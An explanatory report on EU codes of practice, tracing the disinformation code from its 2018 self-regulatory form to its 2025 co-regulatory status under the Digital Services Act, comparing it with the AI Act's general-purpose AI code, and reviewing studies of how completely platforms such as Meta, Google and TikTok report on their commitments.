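# EU codes of practice before the AI Act: the disinformation code, the Digital Services Act and lessons for general-purpose AI

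## What the European codes are and how they developed

A European code of practice is a written set of promises that companies sign voluntarily, usually at the European Commission's invitation. The 2018 code on disinformation (the disinformation code) applies to online platforms. Its signatories rewrote it in 2022, and since 1 July 2025 it has been recognised under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the AI code) is for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. It falls under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

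Nobody has to sign either code. Both, however, now stand next to legal duties that bind companies whether they sign or not.

### Who is involved

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, including those for the largest online platforms. National authorities oversee smaller services. Under the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022), each member state names one authority as its Digital Services Coordinator, the contact point for everything to do with the Act. The coordinators sit on the European Board for Digital Services. *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2024) describes the Board as essentially a pan-European supervisor made up of national regulators. The Commission and the Board each had to assess the disinformation code before it could gain its present status.

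The Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code* listed 42 signatories in February 2025. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, smaller platforms such as Vimeo and Twitch, advertising bodies, campaign groups, technology firms and fact-checkers. Fact-checkers, such as Maldita in Spain and Pagella Politica in Italy, examine published claims and report whether the evidence supports them. They are in an unusual position because they also benefit from the code, in which platforms promise to use their work and to contribute fairly to its cost. One large platform, X (formerly Twitter), was missing, which Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* called a "notable exception".

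For AI, the central body is the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. In the AI Act, "AI Office" is another name for the Commission acting in this role, so it is not an independent agency. A separate European Artificial Intelligence Board represents the member states.

### Promises with and without a law behind them

Lawyers classify such arrangements by how much legal backing they have. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) contains the EU's classic definitions. In self-regulation, companies, associations or other private bodies adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". In co-regulation, an EU law sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field with achieving them.

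The 2018 disinformation code was self-regulatory. Platforms and the advertising industry agreed on it among themselves, no EU law obliged them to act against disinformation as such, and the Commission could criticise a company for breaking a promise but could not fine it for that. The converted code, in force under the DSA since July 2025, is co-regulatory. The DSA obliges the largest platforms to reduce certain risks, the code sets out ways to do so, and auditors check each year whether those platforms have kept the commitments they chose. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) also describes the change as a move from a self-regulatory to a co-regulatory instrument.

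The law around the code has changed far more than its wording, which is still that of 2022 apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble. The arrangement was already partly public three years before the text had any legal effect, because the 2022 code set up a permanent task-force of signatories and public bodies, chaired by the Commission.

### What the DSA asks of the largest services

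The DSA's heaviest duties fall on very large platforms. These are online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has formally designated. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), nearly half of the companies on the list come from outside the United States, including the European retailer Zalando and the Chinese marketplace Temu. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, with ChatGPT designated as a search engine.

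A very large platform must first work out what harm its service may do to society. It repeats this risk assessment at least once a year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act names four groups of risk to cover:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression or privacy;
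- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, together with gender-based violence.

Disinformation belongs mainly to the third group, though false health claims can fall under the fourth. The company has to examine what users post and also its own systems, including the recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), the content moderation rules and the way it selects advertisements.

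Next, the platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. The Act lists possible measures, such as changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, adjusting advertising systems, and cooperating with other companies through a code of conduct. It does not specify which measures a platform must use for a given risk, so two platforms with the same problem may lawfully choose different remedies. A regulator who thinks a remedy is too weak has only the general standard to argue from. Codes are meant to supply much of the missing detail.

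The platform must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the Act and kept any commitments it made under a recognised code. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can ask for information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and adopt a decision. As Peers explains, that decision can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover and an order to change its practices. A company can in effect settle the case and avoid the fine by offering binding changes before the final decision.

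### Why a code and not a ban

The European Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (2018) proposed no ban on disinformation, although France was already drafting a law on false information that spring. The Commission's definition of disinformation had three parts: the information is demonstrably false or misleading, someone produces and circulates it to make money or to mislead people on purpose, and it could harm the public. The definition excluded reporting errors, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan news.

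Most disinformation is lawful. A person who posts an invented story about a vaccine usually commits no offence. The Commission started from the position that freedom of expression generally protects legal content even when it may be harmful, and that the first obligation of public authorities towards speech is not to interfere, though removing illegal content may be justified. The European Commission (2021) restated this position in its guidance on strengthening the code, saying that the aim was greater transparency and accountability online "rather than criminalising or prohibiting disinformation as such". Where a false post is also hate speech or terrorist content, the laws against those things apply as usual.

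A ban would be hard to apply because the definition of disinformation depends on the author's motive and on possible harm, and a court would have to establish both for each post. Much of the spread, however, comes from things that platforms control. The 2018 communication traced it to algorithms that favour sensational content, advertising that pays by the click, and automated or fake accounts that make a story look more popular than it is. A company can close a network of fake accounts, or stop paying a website for advertising space, without a public official having to decide whether a statement is true.

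A serious objection to this reasoning is that a government that may not forbid lawful speech might get much the same result by pressing private companies to promise to suppress it. The 2003 agreement between the EU institutions guarded against this by ruling out both self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". A new agreement replaced it in 2016, before the first disinformation code appeared, but the concern remained. Griffin raises a version of it about codes under the DSA, questioning whether informal instruments are a legitimate place to settle contested political issues if they bind companies in practice.

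The code's defenders can point to its preamble, which requires signatories to interpret every commitment in line with fundamental rights and proportionality. This defence is fairly convincing for fake accounts and advertising money. It is weaker where a platform makes a lawful post less visible, since fewer people then see something its author had a right to publish. The DSA did not remove this difficulty, because it requires very large platforms to consider lawful but misleading content when they assess their risks but does not make such content illegal.

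### How the codes developed

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018) described the first code as the first voluntary agreement by an industry anywhere in the world on standards against disinformation. Within two years the Commission had found serious shortcomings in the code, some of which it attributed to self-regulation itself. Its 2021 guidance asked for a stronger text that could later become a code of conduct under the DSA, which was then only a proposal. Companies that signed in 2022 therefore knew that the code might take on this role. They still signed on their own account, and the Commission stressed that it did not endorse the 2022 code, although it considered that the text as a whole met its expectations. The Commission endorsed the code only in February 2025. According to its *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on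 Disinformation* (2025), the code was to become a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the DSA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2018 | Platforms and the advertising industry agree on the first disinformation code, in force from October |
| 26 May 2021 | The Commission publishes guidance on strengthening the code |
| 16 June 2022 | 34 signatories present the 2022 code |
| 19 October 2022 | The European Parliament and the Council adopt the DSA |
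| May 2023 | Twitter, now X, leaves the disinformation code |
| 13 February 2025 | The Commission and the Board endorse the code's conversion under the DSA |
| 1 July 2025 | The converted code takes legal effect |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the AI code |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |

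The first disinformation code was a promise made before there was a law behind it, and it took almost seven years to gain legal effect. Experts drafted the AI code in under a year, after the AI Act had been passed, to explain how providers could meet duties the Act already contained. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed many rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, the last date in the table.

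### Two terms with two meanings

The DSA and the AI Act name their codes differently. The DSA's legal term is "code of conduct", and the disinformation code, previously a "code of practice", became the Code of Conduct on Disinformation when it was converted. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, a "code of practice" helps providers of general-purpose AI models meet duties that already bind them. Under Article 95, a "code of conduct" encourages companies to voluntarily apply the requirements for high-risk AI systems to other AI systems. The AI Act's code of practice is therefore more like the DSA's code of conduct than the AI Act's own code of conduct is.

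"Systemic risk" appears in both laws too. Griffin points out that the DSA never defines the term and only gives examples, the four groups listed above. All four involve harm to society from the design or use of a service with a very large number of users. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products others build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes a model to be that capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

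A service falls under the DSA's systemic-risk rules because of its number of users, while a model falls under the AI Act's chiefly because of its capability. A social network with simple software can therefore pose systemic risks only in the DSA's sense, and a powerful new model with few users only in the AI Act's. Both laws can also apply to the same product. The DSA applies to ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the AI Act applies to its underlying models.

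### What a promise can add

Signing either code does not prove that a company obeys the law. A recital of the DSA, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, makes clear that participating in a code does not in itself count as compliance. The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that the AI Act's codes of practice likewise give no presumption of conformity, the legal rule that anyone who follows a given standard is treated as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The legal duties apply to companies whether or not they sign.

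Griffin argues that codes add a good deal to the law because they turn vague duties into specific actions that regulators can hold a company to. For the largest platforms, she considers participation and compliance mandatory in practice. The DSA's recitals, however, leave companies free to decide whether to take part. If Griffin is right, a code creates detailed obligations that no parliament has voted on, but if companies can refuse or leave with few consequences, it may contain little beyond what its signatories were willing to do anyway. Deciding which view is closer to the truth requires evidence of what companies have reported, what auditors have been able to check, and what has happened to companies that left, because the wording of the DSA and the AI Act cannot settle the question. The disinformation code has years of evidence on all three points, whereas the Commission has been able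 to enforce the duties behind the AI code only since August 2026.

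## What signatories promised in 2018 and 2022

The disinformation code consists mainly of commitments, numbered sentences that usually open with "Relevant Signatories commit to". A signatory is "relevant" only if it has accepted that commitment. Both the 2018 and 2022 texts work this way, but the 2022 text adds several layers of detail beneath each commitment because the 2018 promises had proved very hard to check.

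### The 2018 text

The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, as the 2018 text is called, has 15 commitments in five areas:

- advertising placements, meaning the money that reaches websites and accounts spreading disinformation (one commitment);
- political and issue-based advertising (three);
- the integrity of services, chiefly fake accounts and automated ones, known as bots (two);
- tools and information for consumers (five);
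- support for researchers and fact-checkers (four).

Six more numbered items cover reporting and follow-up, which is presumably why the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) puts the number of commitments at 21.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the disinformation code on 16 October 2018, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018). Five trade associations signed with them, one for online platforms and four for advertisers and the advertising industry. The associations took on no obligations for their members, so the World Federation of Advertisers' signature did not bind any advertisers. Microsoft signed in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020.

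Commitment 3 is typical of the drafting. Signatories promise to publish information about political advertising, which "could include actual sponsor identity and amounts spent". Because of the word "could", a platform that published its political advertisements without saying who paid for them would still keep its promise. For issue-based advertising, which deals with topics such as health or the environment rather than a candidate, Commitment 4 requires only "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosure. Commitment 1 requires signatories to have policies on advertising money and lists what those policies may contain "as appropriate".

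A few commitments were firmer. Signatories promised not to prohibit or discourage good-faith research on their platforms, and to select an independent organisation to review their yearly reports. Outsiders could easily check the second promise, which the signatories never kept.

The wording was loose partly because signatories have different purposes, technologies and audiences, as the preamble notes. A browser maker cannot do everything that a social network can. The code also says that companies should not delete lawful content merely because someone thinks it false, and that governments should not compel them to. That ruled out a simple promise to remove false posts, so signatories made promises about policies, tools and investments, which are harder to state precisely.

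Signatories also risked little by breaking a commitment. *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice* (Ten Thije, 2019) describes the code as a non-binding agreement. If a company refused to honour its commitments, the other signatories could invite it to withdraw, but only after trying every reasonable alternative.

### Who wrote it and who objected

In May 2018 the Commission convened a Multistakeholder Forum and divided it into two groups. A Working Group of platforms and advertising bodies wrote the code. A Sounding Board drawn from the media, civil society, fact-checking and universities commented on the drafts and gave a final opinion.

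On 17 September, nine days before publication, the two groups disagreed sharply. According to the minutes, the European Commission's *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), the Board's spokesperson said it could not support the draft, which had vague commitments, no quantifiable indicators and no mechanism to ensure compliance. Separately, some members worried about who would decide what counted as disinformation. The representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists then left the meeting.

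Those who stayed discussed possible amendments, and the published code shows which ones the Working Group accepted. It contains a line protecting anonymous accounts and treats expulsion as a last resort. It does not require platforms to disclose the criteria advertisers use to target political messages, although the Commission had suggested this. The Commission and the Board had also wanted the promise on advertising money to cover all sites that spread disinformation, but the final text still gives sites that misrepresent who they are as its example.

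In *The Sounding Board’s Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), the Sounding Board of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation Online found "no clear and meaningful commitments" and no measurable objectives in the code. It concluded that the code was "by no means self-regulation", because an EU definition requires those who regulate themselves to monitor and enforce their own rules, and the code provided no means of doing either.

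The Working Group's spokesperson, Siada El Ramly, defended the code in a statement carried by AIM, the European brands association, as the non-regulatory first step that the Commission's own expert group had recommended. In December 2018, the European Commission also called the code a first step and considered it consistent with its principles for self-regulation, but warned that it might propose regulation if the results were poor. It also listed the data it wanted for each commitment and country, including the share of political advertisements that were properly labelled and the number of fake accounts that platforms had disabled. These were in effect the indicators that the Working Group had left out, but the Commission could only request them because companies had not promised to provide these particular figures.

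### What the 2020 assessments found

ERGA, the group of national audiovisual regulators that advises the Commission, tried to find out what the signatories had done in individual countries (ERGA, 2020). Regulators in 13 member states examined the commitments to consumers and researchers, and a few also examined the other areas. They had expected to use the companies' self-assessments and an independent review, but the self-assessments contained very little national data and there was no independent review. ERGA and the Commission sent the platforms country-specific questions in November 2019, but the answers were again generic. The regulators had to rely on interviews with researchers and fact-checkers, and on what they could see through ordinary user accounts.

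Platforms carried out their commitments on political advertising unevenly. On Facebook, the "Paid for by" notice disappeared when a user shared a political advertisement, because the system then treated the advertisement as an ordinary post. The Hungarian regulator reviewed 816 Facebook advertisements and found that some from political organisations had no political label, even in the company's public advertising library. In Poland, Twitter's advertising archive was unavailable for the two weeks before the October 2019 election and came back just after polling day.

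ERGA gave four reasons why the code was not working well enough:

- The measures were too general, with too few definitions, to monitor or compare.
- Platforms did not always carry them out, or not effectively.
- Nobody could independently verify the self-reports, whose figures usually covered the whole EU.
- Platforms met the same commitment in quite different ways. Facebook, for instance, hired fact-checkers, Google offered them tools and some training, and Twitter had no regular collaboration with them.

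It added that important services, including WhatsApp, had not signed at all.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) drew on ERGA's work, the self-assessments, a consultancy study and the Commission's own report on the 2019 European elections. The Commission credited the code with getting the main platforms to label political advertisements and list them in searchable libraries before those elections, for the first time in the EU. It grouped the code's shortcomings under four headings.

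Platforms applied the code inconsistently. On advertising money, they had mostly pursued the "low-hanging fruit" of imposter websites. It was unclear whether they had acted against sites that openly and persistently spread disinformation, a gap the Forum had discussed in September 2018. Much of the data was also unusable for assessing what platforms had done in Europe. For example, Facebook had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but such global totals are little help in assessing any one country.

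Definitions were missing. Platforms had promised to work out what "issue-based advertising" meant, and only Facebook did so.

The code did not cover some important practices, including paid-for "likes" and the targeting of political messages at very small groups of voters. The Commission grouped the code's weak performance indicators with these gaps. Signatories had argued that the indicators needed to be loosely defined because their businesses differed, but this made it impossible to compare platforms.

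The last group of problems came from self-regulation itself. Those who spread disinformation could move to platforms that had not signed. The code created no independent oversight and gave users no way to complain when a platform wrongly made their posts less visible. Signatories never managed to engage a suitable outside reviewer, which both the Commission and ERGA treated as a breach of the code.

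The findings about the code's text and the platforms' reporting are strong, because regulators in many countries ran into the same obstacles. The findings about what the platforms did are weaker, because ERGA often could not tell whether a platform had broken a commitment or had kept it without reporting it. Neither assessment could show whether Europeans were seeing less disinformation. ERGA's main recommendation, a move to co-regulation, would also have given its own members more to do, though the Commission's consultants also called for a legal backstop.

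### From the guidance to the 2022 code

In May 2021 the Commission told the signatories what a better code should contain. According to Wired-Gov's *Commission presents guidance to strengthen the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2021), the main demands were that signatories reduce the financial incentives for disinformation, cooperate with fact-checkers in all EU countries and languages, give researchers a framework for access to data, and accept monitoring based on clear performance indicators. The European Commission's *Guidance on Strengthening the Code of Practice on Disinformation* also called for a Transparency Centre, where signatories would publish their policies and figures, and a permanent task-force chaired by the Commission.

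Signatories also wrote the 2022 code, but the group was larger and more varied than in 2018. According to the European Commission, an assembly of existing and prospective signatories met on 8 July 2021, agreed on working rules and issued an open call for others to join. Fact-checkers and campaign groups, which could only advise in 2018, now took part as prospective signatories. They and the companies became the first 34 signatories.

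The new text is far longer. The European Commission counts 44 commitments and 128 measures, although the code's own website lists 43 commitments. Measures are the specific actions that fulfil each commitment. Signatories report on them through reporting elements, which require a description, such as the text of a policy, and service-level indicators, which require a figure, often for each member state. Very large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation gave signatories six months to carry out their commitments and a seventh month to submit a first report.

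This structure addresses much of the 2020 criticism. The term "service-level indicator" comes from that year's discussion, when the consultants proposed two sets of figures. Service-level indicators would measure each platform's performance. Structural indicators would use samples of internet users in every member state to estimate how much disinformation people encountered. The 2022 code contains many service-level indicators. It also commits signatories to work towards structural indicators, and they have since published an initial set.

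The Task-force brings signatories together with representatives of the media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers. Part of its job is to keep the text up to date, and some of the measures are plans for further work. Measure 1.1, for example, sets up a working group to find a way of measuring how much advertising supports sources of disinformation, and to recommend an additional indicator within six months. The consultants had proposed a much more concrete indicator in 2020, the total advertising income of the 100 most prominent disinformation websites.

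The Commission had wanted a sharper distinction between disinformation, honest error and foreign influence operations, but the preamble groups all three under the term "Disinformation" for the rest of the code. This broadens the signatories' commitments but does not help anyone decide which response suits which problem.

### One measure from top to bottom

Measure 2.1, in the code's advertising section, covers advertisements that themselves contain disinformation. Meta's *Facebook Report March 2026* (2026) shows how a large signatory answers the questions under this measure. Its figures cover July to December 2025 in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

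| Level | What the code requires | Meta's answer for Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 2 | Prevent the misuse of advertising systems to spread disinformation in advertisements | Accepted |
| Measure 2.1 | Develop, deploy and enforce "appropriate and tailored" policies against harmful disinformation in advertisements | Accepted |
| Reporting element 2.1.1 | Describe these policies and link to them | Meta bans advertisements that break its misinformation rules or contain material that fact-checkers have rated, for example, false or altered |
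| Service-level indicator 2.1.1 | Give figures on the enforcement of each policy, by country or language | Over 250,000 advertisements removed from Facebook and Instagram, with figures for 30 countries |

The 2022 code is more specific than the 2018 code. A signatory must have a policy, publish it, enforce it and count the actions it has taken in each country. If it leaves a field in its report empty, anyone can see the omission.

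The company still decides what counts as an "appropriate and tailored" policy. The code sets no target for the indicator and does not require companies to report how many such advertisements ran undetected. If the figure doubled, the cause might be better detection or more disinformation.

The indicator calls for figures on each policy described in the written part, but Meta also gives only one combined number for its rules on harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or a census. Readers therefore cannot tell how many advertisements Meta rejected because of a fact-checker's rating, although those ratings are central to the policy it describes.

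Some of the national figures are very unlikely to be right. For Germany, Meta reports over 23,000 removals under these rules, but only "over 21,000" removals for any reason. For Estonia, the figures are over 2,700 and over 700. The columns add up to roughly Meta's stated totals, so some figures are probably listed under the wrong country. The indicator for Measure 2.3 also covers how many people the removed advertisements had reached, but Meta repeats the same table and gives no figure for reach.

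### What a signature covers

The most important information about what a company signed is in its subscription document, where it states which commitments and measures it accepts, and for which of its services. Google, for example, signed for its search engine, YouTube and its advertising business. If a company leaves out a measure as not relevant, it must explain why.

Signatories' commitments differed from the start. As the European Commission noted, every platform that signed in 2018 except Twitter accepted all the commitments. Twitter left out Commitment 7, on helping people to judge news that may be false, and Commitment 8, on giving priority to authoritative information in automatic rankings. Both concern what users see in their feeds, which is central to a service like Twitter's.

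Under the 2022 code, a signatory can also choose which measures to accept within a commitment. Meta lists Measures 2.1 to 2.3 for Facebook but not 2.4, which commits a company to telling advertisers which rule they have broken and reporting how many of them appealed successfully. Smaller services may write their own, lighter versions of the measures or submit a plan for reaching the full ones over time. Fact-checking organisations and software firms accept the commitments that suit their roles. The 34 signatories of 2022 therefore made many different sets of promises.

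A company may subscribe to a measure that no longer applies to anything on its platform. Facebook reports subscribing to five measures on the labelling of political and issue advertisements. But Meta has not allowed such advertisements in the EU since 6 October 2025, blaming what it calls the unworkable requirements of a new EU regulation on political advertising. Under several of the measures, Facebook reports only that decision. It has formally promised more than a platform that never subscribed to these measures, but the promise currently makes no difference to its users.

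A code that covers search engines, social networks and advertising firms has to let signatories choose among its commitments, but this makes each signatory the first judge of which ones are relevant to it. In 2018 the Forum discussed having the outside reviewer check whether companies had subscribed to everything that applied to them, although the check never took place because there was no reviewer. The present preamble requires a signatory to discuss any change to its subscription with the Task-force, but not to get the Task-force's agreement.

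### Why the Commission did not endorse it

Signatories' freedom to choose their commitments helps explain why the European Commission declined to endorse the 2022 code, even though it found that the code as a whole met its expectations. The Commission said that the signatories had written the code, decided which commitments to accept, and were responsible for carrying them out effectively.

The Commission could check the complete text against its guidance and find the requested parts there, yet still not endorse the code. No company had to accept the complete text, and in June 2022 none had yet reported under it. An endorsement might have looked like approval of whichever commitments each signatory had selected. It would also have meant the EU's executive was backing private rules that affect lawful speech, four months before the DSA, with its procedure for assessing such codes, was adopted.

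The Commission was closely involved in the 2022 code, since it had written the guidance and was to chair the Task-force. But the signatories were still answerable for what they left out of the text.

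## Whether self-reporting shows that promises are kept

A company that signs the disinformation code promises to report on what it has done. Its reports can be evidence of four different things:

- The company filed a report.
- The report answers the questions in the code.
- The company carried out the measures it describes.
- Disinformation fell.

Signatories publish their reports on the code's website, so anyone can check whether a company has filed one. Outsiders can also check whether the answers are complete by comparing each one with its question, although the reports run to hundreds of pages. Outsiders need evidence from elsewhere to find out whether a company carried out a measure. To show that disinformation fell, they have to measure what users see, because a company's count of its own actions does not measure that.

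### What the first reports left out

Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, examined the 859 pages of first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published under the 2022 code in early 2023. For each measure, coders recorded whether any written information was missing and whether any figures were missing, and marked the answer 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Figures counted as missing if the company had used an unsuitable method or had left out national data that the code asked for. Two coders worked independently on each chapter, and the lead authors settled disagreements between them. The coders scored six of the code's nine chapters, leaving out the three on how the code itself is run, where many measures have no reporting elements.

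| Company | Average mark | Measures with figures missing | Measures with written information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 64% | 55% |
| All except Twitter | 2.0 | 58% | 49% |

The overall figures of 55% and 64% are the shares of measures with at least one missing detail, not the shares of questions that companies left unanswered. Twitter's very thin report also pushes both figures up.

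The chapter on support for researchers had the lowest average mark, 1.6, and 83% of its measures lacked written information. The chapter on fact-checkers had the second lowest, 1.7. In the chapter on fake accounts and other manipulation, 94% of the measures that called for figures lacked some of them, often because companies gave no national data.

Political advertising did best, with an average of 2.2 and no missing figures. But Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of that chapter, saying they banned such advertising, so the result is based mainly on Google and Meta. Mündges and Park did not test whether the three companies enforced their bans, but cite earlier research that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

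Some answers were long but irrelevant. Meta answered a question about tools that improve critical thinking by describing an Instagram campaign on privacy settings and screen time. It wrote "we know this program is working" about its labels on fact-checked posts, but gave little evidence. Google listed its payments to the European Media and Information Fund as support for fact-checkers, but did not mention that fact-checking is only one of the fund's four areas of spending.

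The study is good evidence of whether companies answered the questions, though the marks involve judgement and cover only the first round of reports. Mündges and Park did not set out to check whether the answers were true, and a complete answer can still be implausible. For example, TikTok reported fake accounts equal to 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta's estimate for its platforms was around 5%.

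### The dispute over common figures

Companies have argued since the first code that their services differ too much for them to report common figures. In 2023 Microsoft was more specific about LinkedIn, saying that it could not compute figures for eight of the 12 manipulative tactics listed in the reporting template. The tactics include networks of automated accounts, fake followers and undisclosed payments to influencers. Microsoft gave figures for the other four.

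Mündges and Park reply that most of these tactics are possible on LinkedIn and that other companies had supplied figures for some of them. They also question the figures Microsoft did give. Microsoft measured fake followers by counting the fake accounts that had followed a LinkedIn profile or page. One fake account can follow many pages, so the number of fake follows was probably much higher.

The companies have a reasonable case against ranking services by such figures. Mündges and Park accept that different products and metrics complicate comparison, and a company that looks harder for fake accounts will report more of them. However, many of the gaps they found had nothing to do with comparison. A company can count its own removals in Slovakia, or say how many agreements it has with fact-checkers there, without first agreeing on a definition with its competitors.

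### What outside experts could confirm

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) also looked for evidence outside the reports. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) covers seven services belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok from January to June 2024. Botan and Meyer chose eight commitments, all on support for users, researchers and fact-checkers, so the study does not cover advertising or fake accounts.

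Two reviewers assessed each service with a fixed list of questions. They first asked whether the company had described a given action in a particular country, such as partnerships with media literacy experts. They then asked whether it had supplied data, like the number of people a campaign reached, and whether they could confirm this from other sources. The ratings combine how complete the reports were with how far the reviewers could verify them.

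| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17: media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High or partial |
| 21: tools for spotting disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| 26: access to non-personal data | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| 27: rules for access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| 28: cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
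| 30: cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 31: use of fact-checks on the service | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 32: information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

TikTok has two ratings for media literacy because the study's summary and its detailed chapter disagree, so the ratings are best read as rough judgements. Botan and Meyer say that readers should consider Microsoft's low ratings alongside the particular risks of Bing and LinkedIn. Their point is a fairer form of the companies' argument about differences between services. Differences in risk may justify a smaller programme, but not a vague account of it.

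The most common problem was that companies listed activities without showing what the activities achieved. TikTok did report how often users decided against sharing a video after seeing a warning, and Google described controlled experiments on its fact-checking panels, but neither company gave a full account of the effect on users.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, EDMO also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about the platforms they work with. A third of the experts were from academia. Their answers about TikTok suggest that a platform can report well on data access without providing useful access. TikTok earned a high rating for its report on data access because it had documented its research interface and published application figures by country, but the survey's overall rating of the access itself was "poor". One researcher found that data from the interface did not match what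 the team had collected directly from the site.

However, that rating and several others in the survey rest on very few experiences. Respondents reported 103 collaborations, 63 of them with Facebook or Instagram and only one with LinkedIn. The study's overall rating for media literacy was low partly because many respondents had nothing to report. Some of the fact-checkers had contracts with the companies they were judging. Mark Zuckerberg also announced changes to Meta's fact-checking partnerships in the United States during the survey period, which may have influenced the answers.

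The EDMO results show that similar information was still missing, above all national figures, evidence of effects, and clear rules on who gets access to data. They cannot show whether reporting had improved since 2023, because the two studies used different scales and different selections of commitments.

### The first reports since conversion

Signatories published the first reports under the converted code in March 2026, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's notice announcing them, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), describes their contents, including special chapters on the war in Ukraine and elections, but does not assess their quality. Facebook's report gives national figures, which companies often left out in 2023, for several advertising measures. One table shows how many political and issue advertisements carried a "paid for by" notice in each of 30 countries.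 The total was over 810,000, of which over 350,000 came from the Netherlands, which held an election during the period.

Questions about use and effect got poorer answers. The code calls for data on how well a platform's identity checks on political advertisers work. Meta refers readers to two other entries. One contains only the announcement that it no longer accepts political advertisements in the EU, and the other is a table of advertisements it removed. Mündges and Park had criticised such cross-references in the first reports. The code also calls for data on how much people use the public library of political advertisements, for example each month. Meta replies that it keeps advertisements there for seven years.

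More seriously, the summary in Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) probably mislabels a figure. According to the summary, Meta removed over 11 million advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the half-year, over 6 million of them for violating its misinformation policy. The detailed tables give over 250,000 removals for health misinformation and related abuses, and over 6 million for breaking the rules on political and issue advertising. The summary therefore makes Meta's action against misinformation look about 24 times larger than the tables do. Meta updated the report in June 2026, but the figure is still in the summary.

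The same table on political advertising gives another reason to doubt the national data. For Italy, Meta reports removing over 800,000 advertisements under its political rules, but only "over 210,000" for any reason. Readers can spot such contradictions without access to Meta's systems, but they cannot work out the correct figures.

TikTok and Facebook also differ in which commitments they report on. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists six measures under Commitment 1, on keeping advertising money away from disinformation. Facebook's report has no entry for that commitment. Counting missing answers would not reveal this difference, because a company that does not report on a part of the code leaves no blank answers there.

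In its September 2025 report, TikTok said it had proactively removed more than 97% of videos that violated its integrity and authenticity rules. This headline figure is global, so it gives no information about any EU country, a weakness that regulators had already criticised under the 2018 code. It also cannot include violating videos that TikTok never found.

### Measuring what users see

In Commitment 41 of the 2022 code, signatories promised to develop structural indicators for checking the code's results. EDMO proposed a set in September 2022 that covered, among other things, how widespread disinformation was, who spread it and who saw it. The platforms offered data that autumn, but it did not allow satisfactory comparisons. They said they had done all they could, given the deadlines and legal constraints.

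The signatories' working group then hired TrustLab, a company that monitors harmful content. *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (Code of Practice on Disinformation, 2023) contains the results of TrustLab's pilot in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned the study, which covered their own services and Twitter.

TrustLab entered keywords associated with disinformation into each platform's search box and collected 6,155 posts and 4,460 accounts. Its main measure, "discoverability", is the share of false or misleading posts among the results. The share was highest on Twitter, at about 43%, followed by Facebook at 31%, and lowest on YouTube at 8%. False or misleading posts on Twitter drew almost twice as much engagement as the other Twitter posts in the sample.

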